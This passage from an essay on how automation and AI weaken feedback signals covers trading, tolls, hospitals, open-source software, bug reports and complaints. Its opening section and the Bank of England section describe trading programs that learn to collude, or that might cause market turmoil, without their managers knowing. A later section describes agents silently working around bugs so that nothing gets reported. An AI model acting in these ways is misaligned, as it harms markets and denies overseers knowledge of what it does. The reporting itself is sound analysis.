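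Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji tested this possibility in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). In their simulated market, a few speculators know more than others about what an asset is worth. Other people buy and sell for unrelated reasons, which adds noise, and the price responds to the total of all orders. Large orders push the price toward the asset's true value and use up the profit, so the speculators earn the most as a group if each trades cautiously, though each is tempted to trade more than the rest.

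The researchers replaced the speculators with programs that learn by trial and error. None of them could send messages, and none had instructions to cooperate. Each program keeps an estimate of how profitable every possible order is in a given situation. It usually picks the order with the highest estimate and sometimes experiments. After each trade it updates the estimate:

new estimate = (1 − a) × old estimate + a × (profit + discounted value of the best next choice)

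Here a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the latest result counts. After many rounds, the programs earned more than they would have by competing, and prices reflected less of the programs' information. The researchers found two ways this happened.

When there was little noise, the programs learned to deter each other from trading too aggressively. If one did, the price moved further than usual, which signaled the others to trade aggressively too. Their response wiped out the gain, so restraint was more profitable.

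When there was a lot of noise, the programs all learned the same mistake. Suppose a large order is equally likely to earn $30 or lose $20, an average gain of $5, while a small order always earns $3. Suppose also that future profits are ignored and a is 0.5. If a program correctly values the large order at $5 but loses when it tries one, its estimate drops to 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−20) = −$7.50. It then switches to the small order, and its estimate for the large one stays wrong unless it experiments again. The error from a lucky win is less lasting, because the program keeps placing large orders and eventually takes losses that bring the estimate down. If all the programs become too cautious in this way, they all profit.

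The second result is arguably not collusion, since no program is responding to any other. It also looks fragile, because a firm with a better learning method could trade more boldly and take the profit. Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel raised a related objection to earlier simulations, in which similar programs set prices in shops. They argued that the programs needed so many rounds to learn that their behavior was weak evidence about real markets. Real trading firms also use different methods, change them often and face new competitors.

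Nobody has shown that trading programs in a real financial market have learned to collude. The nearest evidence from a real market comes from German gas stations. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that profit margins rose in places with two stations once both appeared to have adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. They had to infer from the prices which stations used the software, and a gas station has far fewer rivals than a trader in a large stock.

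Unlike the people who read the banks' chat messages, an investigator who suspected this could run the programs again, make one of them trade more aggressively, and see whether the others punished it. She would need the programs of every firm involved, as they were on the day.

### Cheaper trading and better records

Most investors have gained from the move to screens. Coval and Shumway cite a comparison of two exchanges that traded futures on the same German government bond in the 1990s, one in a pit and one by computer. The gap between buying and selling prices, a cost to anyone who trades, was generally smaller on the electronic exchange, which had taken 81 percent of the business by April 1998. Traders tended to return to the pit when prices were volatile, which fits the idea that they could learn something there that they could not learn from screens. Evidently most of them did not think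 this was worth the extra cost on an ordinary day.

It is also hard to show that automation has made markets more volatile in general. The futures industry, which had an interest in the result, studied 15 contracts on four exchanges and found no apparent effect from algorithmic or high-frequency trading (Flanagan, 2013, *FIA Releases Futures Volatility Study*). Lochstoer and Muir (2025), in *(Why) Have Financial Markets Become More Volatile?*, find that the volatility of the American stock market has doubled since the middle of the 20th century. They attribute this to the growth of trading in whole indexes through futures and funds, citing evidence from changes in trading hours and the introduction of a new index future. Computers made such trading easier, but people can also trade an index by hand.

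The pit's records were poor. Clerks in Chicago worked out the time of each trade from handwritten cards, and often guessed. If trades had been spread evenly, about 1.7 percent would have fallen on the first second of a minute, but Coval and Shumway found that 5.8 percent did, and another 7.6 percent fell on the next second. An electronic exchange records every order, including canceled ones. After the flash crash, the SEC ordered the industry to build a single database to track each order in American stocks and options from start to finish.

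The signal that Grossman said was missing in 1987 has also partly returned. Options on stock indexes now trade in enormous quantities, and the Chicago options exchange uses their prices to publish the VIX, a continuous measure of how much investors expect the market to move. But people trade options for many reasons, and the price combines them all. A high VIX therefore shows that investors are paying a lot for protection, but not which computer programs will sell after a fall or whether they will all sell at once. Trading records don't show this either, because they cover only what each program has already done.

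### What regulators can see of shared models

Regulators now have a similar worry about AI. If many firms rely on the same few models, or train their own on the same data, they may sell the same assets at the same time. In Grossman's terms, the unknown is the share of the market that will react the same way.

In an April 2025 report on AI in the financial system, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar models could take similar positions and make a shock worse. It also warned that trading programs might learn that turmoil is profitable and act to cause it, or collude without their managers intending or knowing it. The committee described these as risks that could arise as firms used AI more, and did not report that any had occurred.

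How far firms depend on the same AI suppliers is only partly known. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the three most common suppliers accounted for 44 percent of all the model suppliers firms named. Nearly half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used. The survey covered every kind of use, from answering customers to detecting fraud, so it doesn't show how many trading decisions depend on one model. Supplier names are also only a rough guide to whether firms will trade alike. Two firms can take opposite sides of a trade using the same model if they give it different data and instructions, and models from rival companies may behave similarly because they were trained on the same text.

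International bodies have run into the same difficulty. In March 2025 the International Organization of Securities Commissions listed dependence on a small number of outside suppliers among the main risks of AI in capital markets. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, found that most of its members were at an early stage of monitoring such dependence. They lacked data and had no common definitions that would let them combine their figures. In January 2026 a committee of the British Parliament criticized the country's financial authorities for waiting to see what happened and urged them to run stress tests designed for AI.

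A stress test of this kind could supply some of the information Grossman wanted from the price of a put. Regulators would ask every large firm what its systems would buy and sell in the same imaginary market, for example one in which prices had dropped 10 percent. Adding up the answers would show whether the sellers were likely to find buyers. Software makes this easier in one way, because a firm can run its program on the imaginary market instead of guessing what its traders would do. But a program that keeps learning may behave differently by the time prices really fall. Each firm's answer also assumes that it can sell at the prices in the test, which was the portfolio insurers' mistake. To correct for that assumption, regulators would have to work out how far the combined selling would push prices down, then run every program again at the lower prices.

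## Tolls, paperwork and software faults that people stop noticing

Unlike the cost of portfolio insurance, which nobody quoted to the investors who paid it, the price of an electronic toll is posted, but many drivers stop noticing it. Economists have long suspected that governments find it easier to raise taxes that are less salient, meaning that the people who pay them notice them less. Milton Friedman, who helped introduce income tax withholding in the United States during the Second World War, later regretted it for this reason. In *E-ZTax*, Finkelstein (2009) tested the idea on American toll roads, bridges and tunnels.

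### What drivers know about electronic tolls

A driver who pays cash has to find out the toll and hand it over. Systems such as E-ZPass deduct the toll from a prepaid account as the car passes. When the balance drops below a threshold, often $10, the system refills it from the driver's credit card or bank account (Finkelstein 2007, an earlier version of the paper). The card statement shows a charge but does not list the tolls.

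Two surveys asked drivers what toll they had paid on their latest trip. In 2007, Finkelstein questioned 214 people who had taken the Massachusetts Turnpike to an antiques show. The other, from 2004, covered 362 regular users of the bridges and tunnels between New Jersey and New York.

| | Massachusetts, electronic | Massachusetts, cash | New Jersey, electronic | New Jersey, cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
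| Gave no figure when first asked | 62% | 2% | 38% | 20% |
| Gave a wrong figure | 85% | 31% | 83% | 40% |

In Massachusetts the gap hardly changed after Finkelstein adjusted for age, education, local income and the value of the car, all of which might differ between people who choose electronic payment and those who use cash. Electronic payers who got the toll wrong usually guessed too high. In Massachusetts their average error was $1.33, more than the average toll of about $1.15. Drivers who have lost track of the toll in this way are unlikely to notice when it goes up.

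### How much tolls rose

Finkelstein collected toll histories for 123 facilities, averaging 50 years each. Between 1987 and 2005, 87 of them introduced electronic payment, in different years. She could therefore compare how fast each facility's toll grew before and after the change, and use the other facilities to remove the general trend:

toll growth = trend for that year + one-time change on adoption + extra growth under electronic payment

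The extra growth was 1.5 percentage points a year, compared with average toll growth of 2 percent. The one-time change was a drop of about 5 percent, mainly because many facilities gave electronic payers a discount. Electronic payment took about 14 years to level off at 60 percent of tolls. By then, tolls would be higher than under cash by a factor of

e^(−0.051 + 14 × 0.015) = 1.17

or 17 percent. At facilities that never offered a discount, the same calculation gives 36 percent. Other versions, which use the share of drivers paying electronically, give between 23 and 38 percent. Finkelstein sums up the results as 20 to 40 percent. This is partly a projection, because the average facility with electronic payment had used it for only about six years when her data ended. Most of the increase came from raising tolls more often, not from larger rises.

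Drivers also responded less to toll increases. When drivers paid cash, a 10 percent increase reduced traffic by about 0.6 percent. Each additional 5 percentage points of electronic payment weakened that response by about a tenth. If that trend continued in a straight line, the response would disappear when a little under half of tolls were paid electronically. The result comes from only 33 facilities, and even when drivers paid cash, few had changed their plans because of a toll increase.

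The link between tolls and elections also weakened. When drivers paid cash, tolls grew about 1.6 percentage points less in state election years than in other years, presumably because politicians feared annoying voters. Finkelstein found no such slowdown overall when drivers paid electronically. But this change was clear only in years when voters elected the legislature without a governor. It was small and statistically insignificant in years with a governor's race, although voters follow those elections most closely. The evidence that tolls rose is therefore stronger than the evidence that they rose because politicians had less to fear from voters.

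### Other reasons tolls might have risen

Convenience is the most plausible rival explanation. Drivers may be willing to pay more when they no longer queue at a booth, and toll authorities may charge more because of it. If so, tolls should have risen most on roads with many booths, where electronic payment saved the most time. In 1985, someone driving the whole Garden State Parkway had to pay 11 times, compared with twice on the New Jersey Turnpike. Finkelstein found weak evidence that tolls rose less on roads with more stops. She also looked at 40 bridges and tunnels that had halved the number of stops by charging in one direction instead of both, and found that tolls hardly rose in response.

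Costs do not explain the increase either. Electronic collection saves wages, so it gives an authority no reason to charge more. The equipment costs money to install, but the savings cover this within a few years, and the expense could justify a single increase more easily than years of faster growth. An authority might also introduce electronic payment as part of a construction project funded by higher tolls. Finkelstein compiled construction histories for 115 of the facilities, and accounting for these projects did not change her estimate.

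Some doubt remains about timing, because authorities chose when to adopt the system. Finkelstein found no unusual changes in traffic, revenue or tolls in the five years before adoption, as there should have been if authorities were responding to a crisis. She could not rule out that some adopted electronic payment because they expected it to make toll increases easier. That would complicate the estimate, although it would also mean that those authorities believed electronic payment had this effect.

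Finkelstein shows that a restraint on tolls weakened, but higher tolls are not necessarily a harm. Tolls had been growing more slowly than inflation, and local laws generally require authorities to spend the money on the road or bridge itself. She could not find out whether the extra revenue paid for better roads or higher salaries at the toll authority.

The result may not extend to larger taxes. In a study that Finkelstein cites, Libor Dusek found that when American states began withholding income tax from wages, evasion fell but tax rates did not change. His result is also hard to interpret, because states that adopted withholding may already have wanted more revenue.

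Finkelstein studied automated toll payment, not AI. A toll transponder removes the act of paying but makes no judgments. An AI agent that pays household bills would remove that act for many more expenses, but it could also compare prices and object to an increase. Sending people a record of what they paid may not be enough to replace the act of paying. Finkelstein found no clear difference in toll increases between authorities that automatically mailed drivers a monthly statement and those that did not, though her data could not rule out a fairly large one.

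### Nurses who fix each problem themselves

Some problems go unreported even though the people who deal with them notice every one. Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, describe nurses who constantly run into missing supplies, missing information and broken equipment. Their study drew on 239 hours of observing 26 nurses at nine American hospitals, followed by interviews with 12 nurses. They recorded 194 failures, or one every 74 minutes. Of these, 166 were problems that blocked a task, and 28 were errors, such as preparing a patient for a procedure she did not need.

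A workaround is a way of finishing a task without removing the obstacle to it. One night a nurse on a cancer ward ran out of clean linen, so she took several sets from another unit, including some for her colleagues. Her patients got clean beds, but the other unit now had less linen, and nobody responsible for the supply learned that her ward had run out.

For 93 percent of the problems, nurses did only what they needed to continue caring for the patient. For the other 7 percent, they also did something about the cause, which Tucker and Edmondson defined broadly to include any action that drew attention to the problem. At these rates, a nurse would meet five or six problems in an eight-hour shift and draw attention to one every two or three shifts.

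In the formula for reports, the felt share was close to one, at least for the problems, and the reporting share was tiny. This was not because the nurses were careless. Those whom the researchers followed for a whole shift nearly all stayed late without pay, by an average of 45 minutes. Tucker and Edmondson give three reasons that hospitals usually regard as strengths:

- Hospitals train nurses to take personal responsibility for whatever goes wrong.
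- Efficient staffing leaves them no spare time to look into causes.
- Giving nurses more independence means that managers, who could settle a dispute with the laundry or the pharmacy, are often not around.

Nurses also found it satisfying to solve a problem alone, and asking for help could look like incompetence. About 70 percent of those interviewed thought their manager expected them to cope with daily disruptions themselves.

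Each workaround made the next one more likely, because it used up time that the nurse could have spent fixing the cause. Nurses lost an average of 33 minutes per shift to failures that the hospital could have prevented. Tucker and Edmondson estimate the cost at $256,000 a year for a 200-bed hospital. Exhausted nurses eventually resigned, which was a signal to the hospital, but a manager can't tell from a resignation that the linen keeps running out. Hirschman described this difference between leaving (exit) and complaining (voice).

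The sample was small, and one community hospital accounted for a third of the hours. The researchers chose most of the others for their excellent nursing, so the figures may not describe an average hospital. But if reporting is this rare where nursing is unusually good, it is unlikely to be common elsewhere.

Tucker (2016), in *The Impact of Workaround Difficulty on Frontline Employees' Response to Operational Failures*, later tested whether easy workarounds discourage reporting. Nurses in a laboratory had to give medication without knowing that two supplies were missing. The room contained risky substitutes, and Tucker randomly placed half the nurses near a pharmacy that stocked the supplies and half far from it. The nurses who were far away were more likely to suggest an improvement but less likely to fix the problem in a way that hospital policy allowed. In a second experiment, nurses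 facing the difficult workaround followed policy more often if they could easily reach the person responsible for the supplies.

An AI system that deals with such obstacles automatically would make workarounds even easier. If it borrows linen from another unit whenever stocks run low, nurses save time and have one less reason to suggest an improvement. But software can also record every workaround with almost no effort, whereas a nurse has to find time to make a phone call. A hospital that counted these records could learn far more than it does from the 7 percent of problems that nurses mention. The hospital would need to assign someone to read them, which Knight Capital failed to do with its 97 emails.

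### AI that writes the doctor's notes

AI has begun to take over the paperwork that doctors complain about most. An ambient AI scribe records the conversation between a clinician and a patient and drafts the note for the medical record. In UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, Paul Lukac, who led the trial of two scribes, said doctors often spend two hours on paperwork for every hour with patients.

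The trial *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use its competitor Nabla, or work as usual. Nabla reduced the time physicians spent on notes by 9.5 percent compared with physicians working as usual. DAX did not significantly change that time, but both tools seemed to reduce stress and burnout.

A trial in Wisconsin introduced an AI scribe to groups of clinicians at different times, in random order. Documentation time fell by about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) a day, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. Cheng (2026) notes in *Ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers* that exhaustion also fell, but clinicians did not find their work significantly more fulfilling.

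Results vary more among studies without random assignment. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, which covered 263 clinicians in six health systems, burnout among those in outpatient clinics fell from 51.9 to 38.8 percent after 30 days. The study had no comparison group, and people may feel better during their first month with a new tool even if it doesn't help. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a study of one medical group, found no significant change in burnout. A systematic review, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, found only low-certainty evidence that scribes save time and notes that two products dominate the research.

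The study of one medical group also found that physicians reported saving much more time than the computer recorded. Most said they saved hours a week outside clinic hours, but the records showed an average saving of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the survey included everyone and the records covered only heavy users of the scribe. But if the gap is real, physicians' sense of the burden fell by more than the burden itself, and anyone who judged the remaining paperwork by how much doctors complained would underestimate it.

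Scribes may also affect income. Consultant360 reports that notes written with AI led to more accurate diagnostic codes for billing, which could raise or lower a particular bill. A larger study by Rotenstein and colleagues compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted scribes with others at the same five academic institutions. Adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient time, according to *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*. They also saw about half an extra patient a week, according to *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*. The extra visits help waiting patients and bring in revenue, but they use up some of the time the scribe saved.

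Doctors' frustration has been one source of pressure on hospitals, insurers and governments to ask for less paperwork. AI scribes could weaken that pressure. An insurer that wants three more paragraphs in every note will meet less resistance if no doctor has to write them. Researchers cannot tell whether this is happening from results on time, workload and burnout. They could instead count the items that each note must contain, and the formal requests to remove some of them, before and after hospitals adopt scribes.

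Little has probably been lost so far, for two reasons. First, a doctor who spends a tenth less time writing notes still has plenty of reason to complain. Second, the time was a large part of the harm, so software that fills in a pointless form cheaply and accurately removes most of the problem. That is less true if the note is wrong, or if it is longer and the next doctor misses an important detail as a result. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* reports that the scribes in the Los Angeles trial made clinically significant errors that physicians had to correct. Doctors who dislike checking drafts may start complaining again.

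### Programmers who stop asking in public

Programmers used to take many of their problems to Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated in 2024 that ChatGPT had reduced activity there by about 25 percent within six months. They compared Stack Overflow with similar sites whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, so a general decline in such sites should not explain the result. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) cites this estimate and reports that the site's traffic has continued to fall sharply.

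Much of this decline probably means that people got their answers faster. But public questions also show other people where a program is confusing or broken. When a thousand users ask about the same command, its developers can see that they should explain it better or change it. If those users ask a chatbot privately instead, each may get a good answer, but the developers see only that the questions have stopped.

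Koren and colleagues write about open-source software, which anyone may use and modify for free. The people who maintain it have traditionally dealt directly with users, who read the documentation, report bugs and ask questions. In "vibe coding", a person describes the program they want and an AI agent chooses open-source packages and builds it. The person may not know which packages the agent used.

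The paper models two effects. AI makes existing packages easier to use, so developers can build new software more cheaply, which encourages them to produce more. But AI also keeps users away from the documentation and websites where maintainers find customers, employers and recognition. If v is the share of use that goes through AI, and those users bring the maintainer nothing, then

reward per user = original reward × (1 − v)

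Suppose 70 percent of use goes through AI. With the paper's preferred values for the other quantities, the cost of developing a package falls by about 12 percent, but the reward falls by 70 percent. The drop in reward matters much more. Entering these values in the paper's formulas gives the following long-run changes:

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Packages that developers build | −74% |
| Packages they release as open source | −70% |
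| Average quality of released packages | −5% |
| Overall benefit to users | −36% |

Users end up worse off because they have far fewer packages to choose from, even though AI makes each one easier to use. If only developers used AI and everyone else still dealt with maintainers directly, the model predicts that developers would build about 16 percent more packages.

The predicted decline in development depends heavily on the assumption that maintainers get no reward when people use their packages through AI. Some income, such as grants and contracts with large companies, does not depend on who reads the documentation. Koren and colleagues calculate that such sources would have to provide at least 84 percent of maintainers' rewards to keep development at its old level. The exact percentage is uncertain because they took one of the model's main values from research on video games.

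Tailwind, a popular tool for styling websites, is their main example. Its downloads have risen while public questions about it have declined. In a January 2026 comment quoted by Willison (2026), Tailwind's creator, Adam Wathan, wrote that documentation traffic had fallen about 40 percent since early 2023 and revenue was "down close to 80%". The documentation was the only way people found out about the company's paid products. Wathan laid off three of his four engineers, according to The Decoder's *Tailwind's shattered business model is a grim warning*.

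Tailwind shows that a program's use can grow while its income collapses. But revenue fell by more than the roughly 40 percent drop in visits to the documentation, so something else must have contributed. Perhaps AI can now produce designs like the ones Tailwind sells, which would be ordinary competition and not a lost signal. Wathan also felt the loss and spoke up about it. Within days, several companies, including the web-hosting firm Vercel, publicly promised sponsorship, according to PPC Land's *Tech giants rush to sponsor Tailwind CSS after devastating layoffs*. Maintainers of less famous packages may not get the same response.

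The model covers little about lost fault reports. In it, bug reports matter as a form of attention that can lead to paid work, not as information about what is broken. Each package's quality is set by chance during development, and user reports never improve it. The paper suggests that AI companies share their revenue with maintainers according to how much their agents use each package. That could restore maintainers' income, but it wouldn't replace the lost bug reports.

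Missing fault reports could therefore do damage beyond what the model predicts. Suppose a bug affects 1,000 programs that use the same package. If people had built them all and one in a hundred reported the bug, the maintainer would receive ten reports. If AI agents work around it inside each program, as the nurse did with the linen, the maintainer may receive none, and the next agent will meet the same bug. Agents could instead report what they find, although AI-written reports can also overwhelm maintainers. Researchers could plant known bugs in packages and count the reports to measure how often agents quietly work around faults in someone else's code.

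### Loneliness as a signal

AI can also relieve discomfort that warns mainly the person who feels it. The psychologist Paul Bloom argued in a 2025 New Yorker essay that the pain of loneliness is useful because it pushes people to call a friend, apologize after a quarrel or become better company, just as hunger pushes them to look for food. An AI companion, a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner, could take away the feeling while leaving the person just as isolated. A companion that always agrees also gives its user no hint that he is driving other people away.

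This argument assumes that lonely people can do something about their loneliness. A woman of 90 who cannot leave her home and has outlived her friends already knows she is alone. She would learn nothing new from feeling lonelier, and it would not bring her any visitors. If a chatbot comforts her, withholding it to preserve the signal would be cruel, like refusing painkillers to someone with a diagnosed, incurable illness. Bloom accepts that such people have a strong claim to whatever relief AI can offer.

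The same chatbot is also available to a student who has just moved to a new city and could make friends there with some effort. Bloom's worry is much more serious for him, because a few uncomfortable months might get him to join a club. The worry may still be wrong if practicing conversation with a chatbot gives him the confidence to go.

Other people can learn something even from the old woman's loneliness. If she lives in a care home, her complaints may be how her family finds out that the staff have no time to talk to her. Once she has a chatbot, she may be happier and complain less, even though the home is just as short of staff. Her family can ask the home how often someone comes to see her without taking the chatbot away.

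## When AI makes complaining almost free

A chatbot that comforts a care home resident may lead her to complain less, but it can also write a complaint for her family in a minute. The family feels the same harm as before, but AI has taken over the effort of complaining. This raises the reporting share in the formula for reports, so complaints can multiply even though harm has not changed.

### Why effort makes a complaint informative

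A costly signal is an action that observers can learn from because it takes effort or money. A letter that takes an evening to write is an example, since people with trivial grievances seldom go to that trouble. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* makes this point about letters to politicians, where the effort of writing has long shown how much people care about an issue.

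Bayes' rule gives the chance that a complaint is serious:

P(serious | complaint) = q × s ÷ (q × s + (1 − q) × w)

Here q is the share of grievances that are serious, s is the share of people with a serious grievance who write, and w is the share of people with a minor one who write. Suppose 1,000 people have a grievance and 100 of the grievances are serious, so q is 0.1. AI could change who writes in different ways:

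| | s | w | Complaints | Share that are serious | Complaints if serious grievances double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People write by hand | 20% | 1% | 29 | 69% | 48 |
| AI adds few weak complaints | 80% | 8% | 152 | 53% | 224 |
| AI adds many weak complaints | 80% | 40% | 440 | 18% | 480 |

Each complaint is weaker evidence with AI than without it, but the total can be stronger or weaker evidence, depending on how clearly a real change stands out from chance. If people decide independently, the count of handwritten complaints typically varies by about 5, so a rise of 19 is nearly four times the usual variation. When AI adds few weak complaints, the rise of 72 is about eight times the usual variation, so the total is a better signal than it was without AI. When AI adds many, the rise of 40 is only 2.6 times the usual variation, so the total is a worse signal.

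An official who can investigate every complaint gains either way, because she finds 80 serious grievances instead of 20. But in the worst case she has to check 5.5 complaints to find each one, up from about 1.5. As people adopt AI, complaints could also rise from 29 to 152 without any increase in harm.

### What 120,918 bug reports show

Software offers the fullest evidence, because maintainers can often determine whether a reported bug is real. In *Copilot or Culprit?*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied 120,918 bug reports that 101 open-source projects received between January 2024 and September 2026. The projects were 100 popular ones chosen at random and the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. A language model read each report and its discussion, and recorded how the reporter had used AI and whether maintainers confirmed the bug. Another model repeated the work,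 and three human reviewers settled disagreements.

Reports with known or suspected AI involvement rose from 0.7 percent of the total in 2024 to 8.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026. The true share is probably higher, since people don't always say they used AI. The total number of reports to these projects stayed about the same.

| AI's role | Reports | Confirmed | Rejected | Undecided | Confirmed, as a share of decided reports |
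|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped with a bug that a person found | 2,508 | 32% | 21% | 47% | 61% |
| Found the bug | 396 | 26% | 12% | 62% | 68% |
| Suspected by maintainers | 96 | 23% | 36% | 41% | 39% |
| None known | 117,918 | 29% | 28% | 43% | 51% |

When Liu and colleagues compared reports from the same project and quarter, AI involvement made no significant difference to the share of decided reports that maintainers confirmed, although the reports with AI look better in the last column. The figure for suspected AI may be low partly because maintainers have little reason to accuse whoever filed a good report of using AI.

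What reporters used AI for mattered more. If AI had helped to reproduce the bug, the odds of confirmation were 2.25 times as high as without that help, and if it had helped to diagnose the cause, they were 1.42 times as high. Help with writing made no significant difference, as one would expect if polished text is no longer a sign of effort.

AI also makes it easier to write a reproducer, a set of inputs and commands that should make a bug appear on anyone's machine. But a maintainer can check a reproducer by running it. Maintainers rejected 8 of the 34 reproducers (24 percent) that reporters openly attributed to AI, compared with 5 percent of the others. A reproducer can therefore remain good evidence even when it no longer shows that the reporter put in much effort, provided that somebody runs it.

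Maintainers treated the two main uses of AI differently. They took about two actions, such as testing the bug or asking for details, within 30 days of an ordinary report. Reports in which AI had helped a person received 0.46 more actions than similar reports, while those in which AI had found the bug received 0.93 fewer. Fewer than one in five of the AI-discovered bugs got any reply. Projects closed 160 of them within 90 days, 96 of those without a clear verdict.

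This neglect may be partly reasonable. About two thirds of the reports with no known AI involvement came from someone who ran into the problem while using the program, so those bugs had already caused someone trouble. Only 14 percent of AI-discovered bugs were found this way, and about half were found by reading the code. Still, the undecided reports may include serious faults that nobody has run into yet.

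The neglect also makes it harder to tell whether AI reports are improving. Among decided reports with AI involvement, the confirmed share rose by nearly 5 percentage points a quarter. But the undecided share grew from 43 percent in 2024 to 52 percent in 2026, so maintainers may have increasingly judged only the more convincing ones.

Liu and colleagues also submitted 53 bugs found by AI, after people had rerun every reproducer and checked that the program was being used correctly. Maintainers confirmed 37 and rejected 2. These bugs came from fuzzing, which feeds a program unusual inputs to make it fail, so they were probably easier to confirm than suspicions based on reading code.

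### The flood at curl

Security reports caused more trouble at curl, a free program for transferring data that has an estimated 30 billion installations. In *curl 8.23.0*, founder Daniel Stenberg counts six people, including himself, on the team that assesses the reports. Until January 2026, curl paid bounties for finding security flaws, which gave people a reason to submit AI-written claims without checking them.

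Stenberg first tried to discourage such reports, according to LWN, a news site for Linux developers. When a form asked reporters whether they had used AI, they admitted it in three or four reports and then stopped admitting it. People he banned could open new accounts the next day, and shaming them in public only partly worked. The share of reports that curl confirmed as vulnerabilities fell below 5 percent, and the project ended its bounty at the end of January.

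In March, curl returned to HackerOne, its previous reporting platform, still without rewards, as Stenberg had announced in *curl security moves again* (2026). By April 22, the share of reports that were confirmed had recovered to 15 or 16 percent, about the level before AI reports became common. Reports were also arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and nearly all of them involved AI, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026).

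Suppose curl had received 100 reports in some period of 2025 and confirmed 5 as vulnerabilities. In a period of the same length in April, it would have received 200 and confirmed 32. The work of handling reports would not have fallen even though the reports were better, because the number that were not vulnerabilities would also have increased, from 95 to 168. More of those now identified ordinary bugs.

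Ending curl's bounty removed the reward for guessing, which may explain some of the improvement, but better AI probably explains more. When Stenberg asked other projects about their experience, people from more than two dozen, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, described the same trend. His poll was informal, but ending curl's bounty is very unlikely to have improved reports to all those projects.

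Someone has to verify each plausible report, write a fix, work out when the flaw first appeared and publish an explanation. According to *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026), curl was receiving more than one such report a day in May, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg was spending nearly all his days on them, and his wife had told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours. By October he was describing the challenge as "high volume, high quality".

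The extra work had benefits. In September, a researcher at Anthropic used the company's new scanning service to find curl's first high-severity flaw in almost three years, which could in rare conditions let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. But Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that when the service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in November, maintainers confirmed only five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs and four were wrong. Curl had raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability, so the 11 percent confirmed is not strictly comparable with April's figure. Stenberg adds that AI tends to find problems no user has run into.

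On October 26, curl began handling all but the most serious vulnerabilities in public so that more people could help. This also gives attackers longer to exploit a flaw before users install the fix. The early flood of noise at curl lasted only about a year, but the work of checking reports has continued to grow.

AI may eventually reduce that burden too. In the projects that Liu and colleagues studied, the share of maintainers' replies that involved AI rose from 0.07 percent in 2024 to 3.4 percent in the first nine months of 2026. Most of these replies came from bots, and a few projects accounted for most of the AI use.

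### Letters to legislators

A software maintainer can check a bug report by running code that reproduces the bug, but a legislator has no similar way to check whether a letter reflects a constituent's real concern. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators' offices could recognize machine-written letters. Students wrote letters for and against positions on six issues, and GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, wrote new letters based on theirs. Kreps and Kriner then sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators and counted the replies.

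Legislators answered the AI-written emails only about 2 percentage points less often than the students' emails. The gap was almost zero on gun control and health policy, and about 4 points on policing, taxes and reproductive rights. Some of the AI-written emails contained mistakes that revealed their origin, such as one from a "single father" named Rebecca Johnson, but today's models would rarely make that mistake.

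In the experiment, offices gave machine-written letters nearly as much attention as human ones. But a reply may be only a courtesy, and the experiment doesn't show that the letters changed anyone's vote. The students' letters were also written for the experiment, so the opinions in both sets of letters were manufactured.

Fake campaigns existed before language models, but they were easier to detect. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million comments on its rules for internet providers, including seven million from one college student's script. Only 6 percent were unique. A language model can make every comment different, so officials can no longer rely on repeated text to detect a campaign. Software that detects AI writing would not solve the problem, because people with real grievances may also use AI to write their comments.

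### Schools and ombudsmen

Schools have to investigate formal complaints, so even a weak one takes up staff time. Schools Week's *Huge rise in parent complaints driven by AI, headteachers warn* reports that 61 percent of headteachers in England have noticed AI in complaints. A deputy head in Kent received a 58-page complaint about exams and could not work out what the parent mainly wanted. Another school received a four-page complaint about human rights because a teacher had covered a child's verruca with tape before gymnastics.

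Browne Jacobson (2026), a law firm that advises schools on complaints, found in a spring survey that 45 percent of school leaders had seen an increase in apparently AI-written complaints. Among leaders who had received such complaints, 89 percent said they were longer and more complex, and 63 percent said that parents were less willing to talk after using AI. Without a conversation, a school may miss the problem behind the letter. The head of one group of schools told Schools Week that families who complain are often struggling with something the school doesn't know about.

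The problem looks smaller in the United States, though the surveys asked different questions. *Schools Are Fielding Complaints Generated by AI. How You Can Tell* (Prothero, 2025) reports that only 6 percent of American educators were certain they had received an AI-written complaint. Educators who receive one can spend hours on a response that might normally take minutes, according to *Did This Parent Hire a Lawyer?* (Prothero, 2025).

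Nearly all the leaders who spoke to Schools Week said schools had not upheld the AI-written complaints. This is weak evidence that the complaints had no merit, because schools were judging complaints against themselves and the leaders gave no comparable figure for other complaints. Staff also recognize AI most easily when it writes badly, so they may not count the good letters it helped produce.

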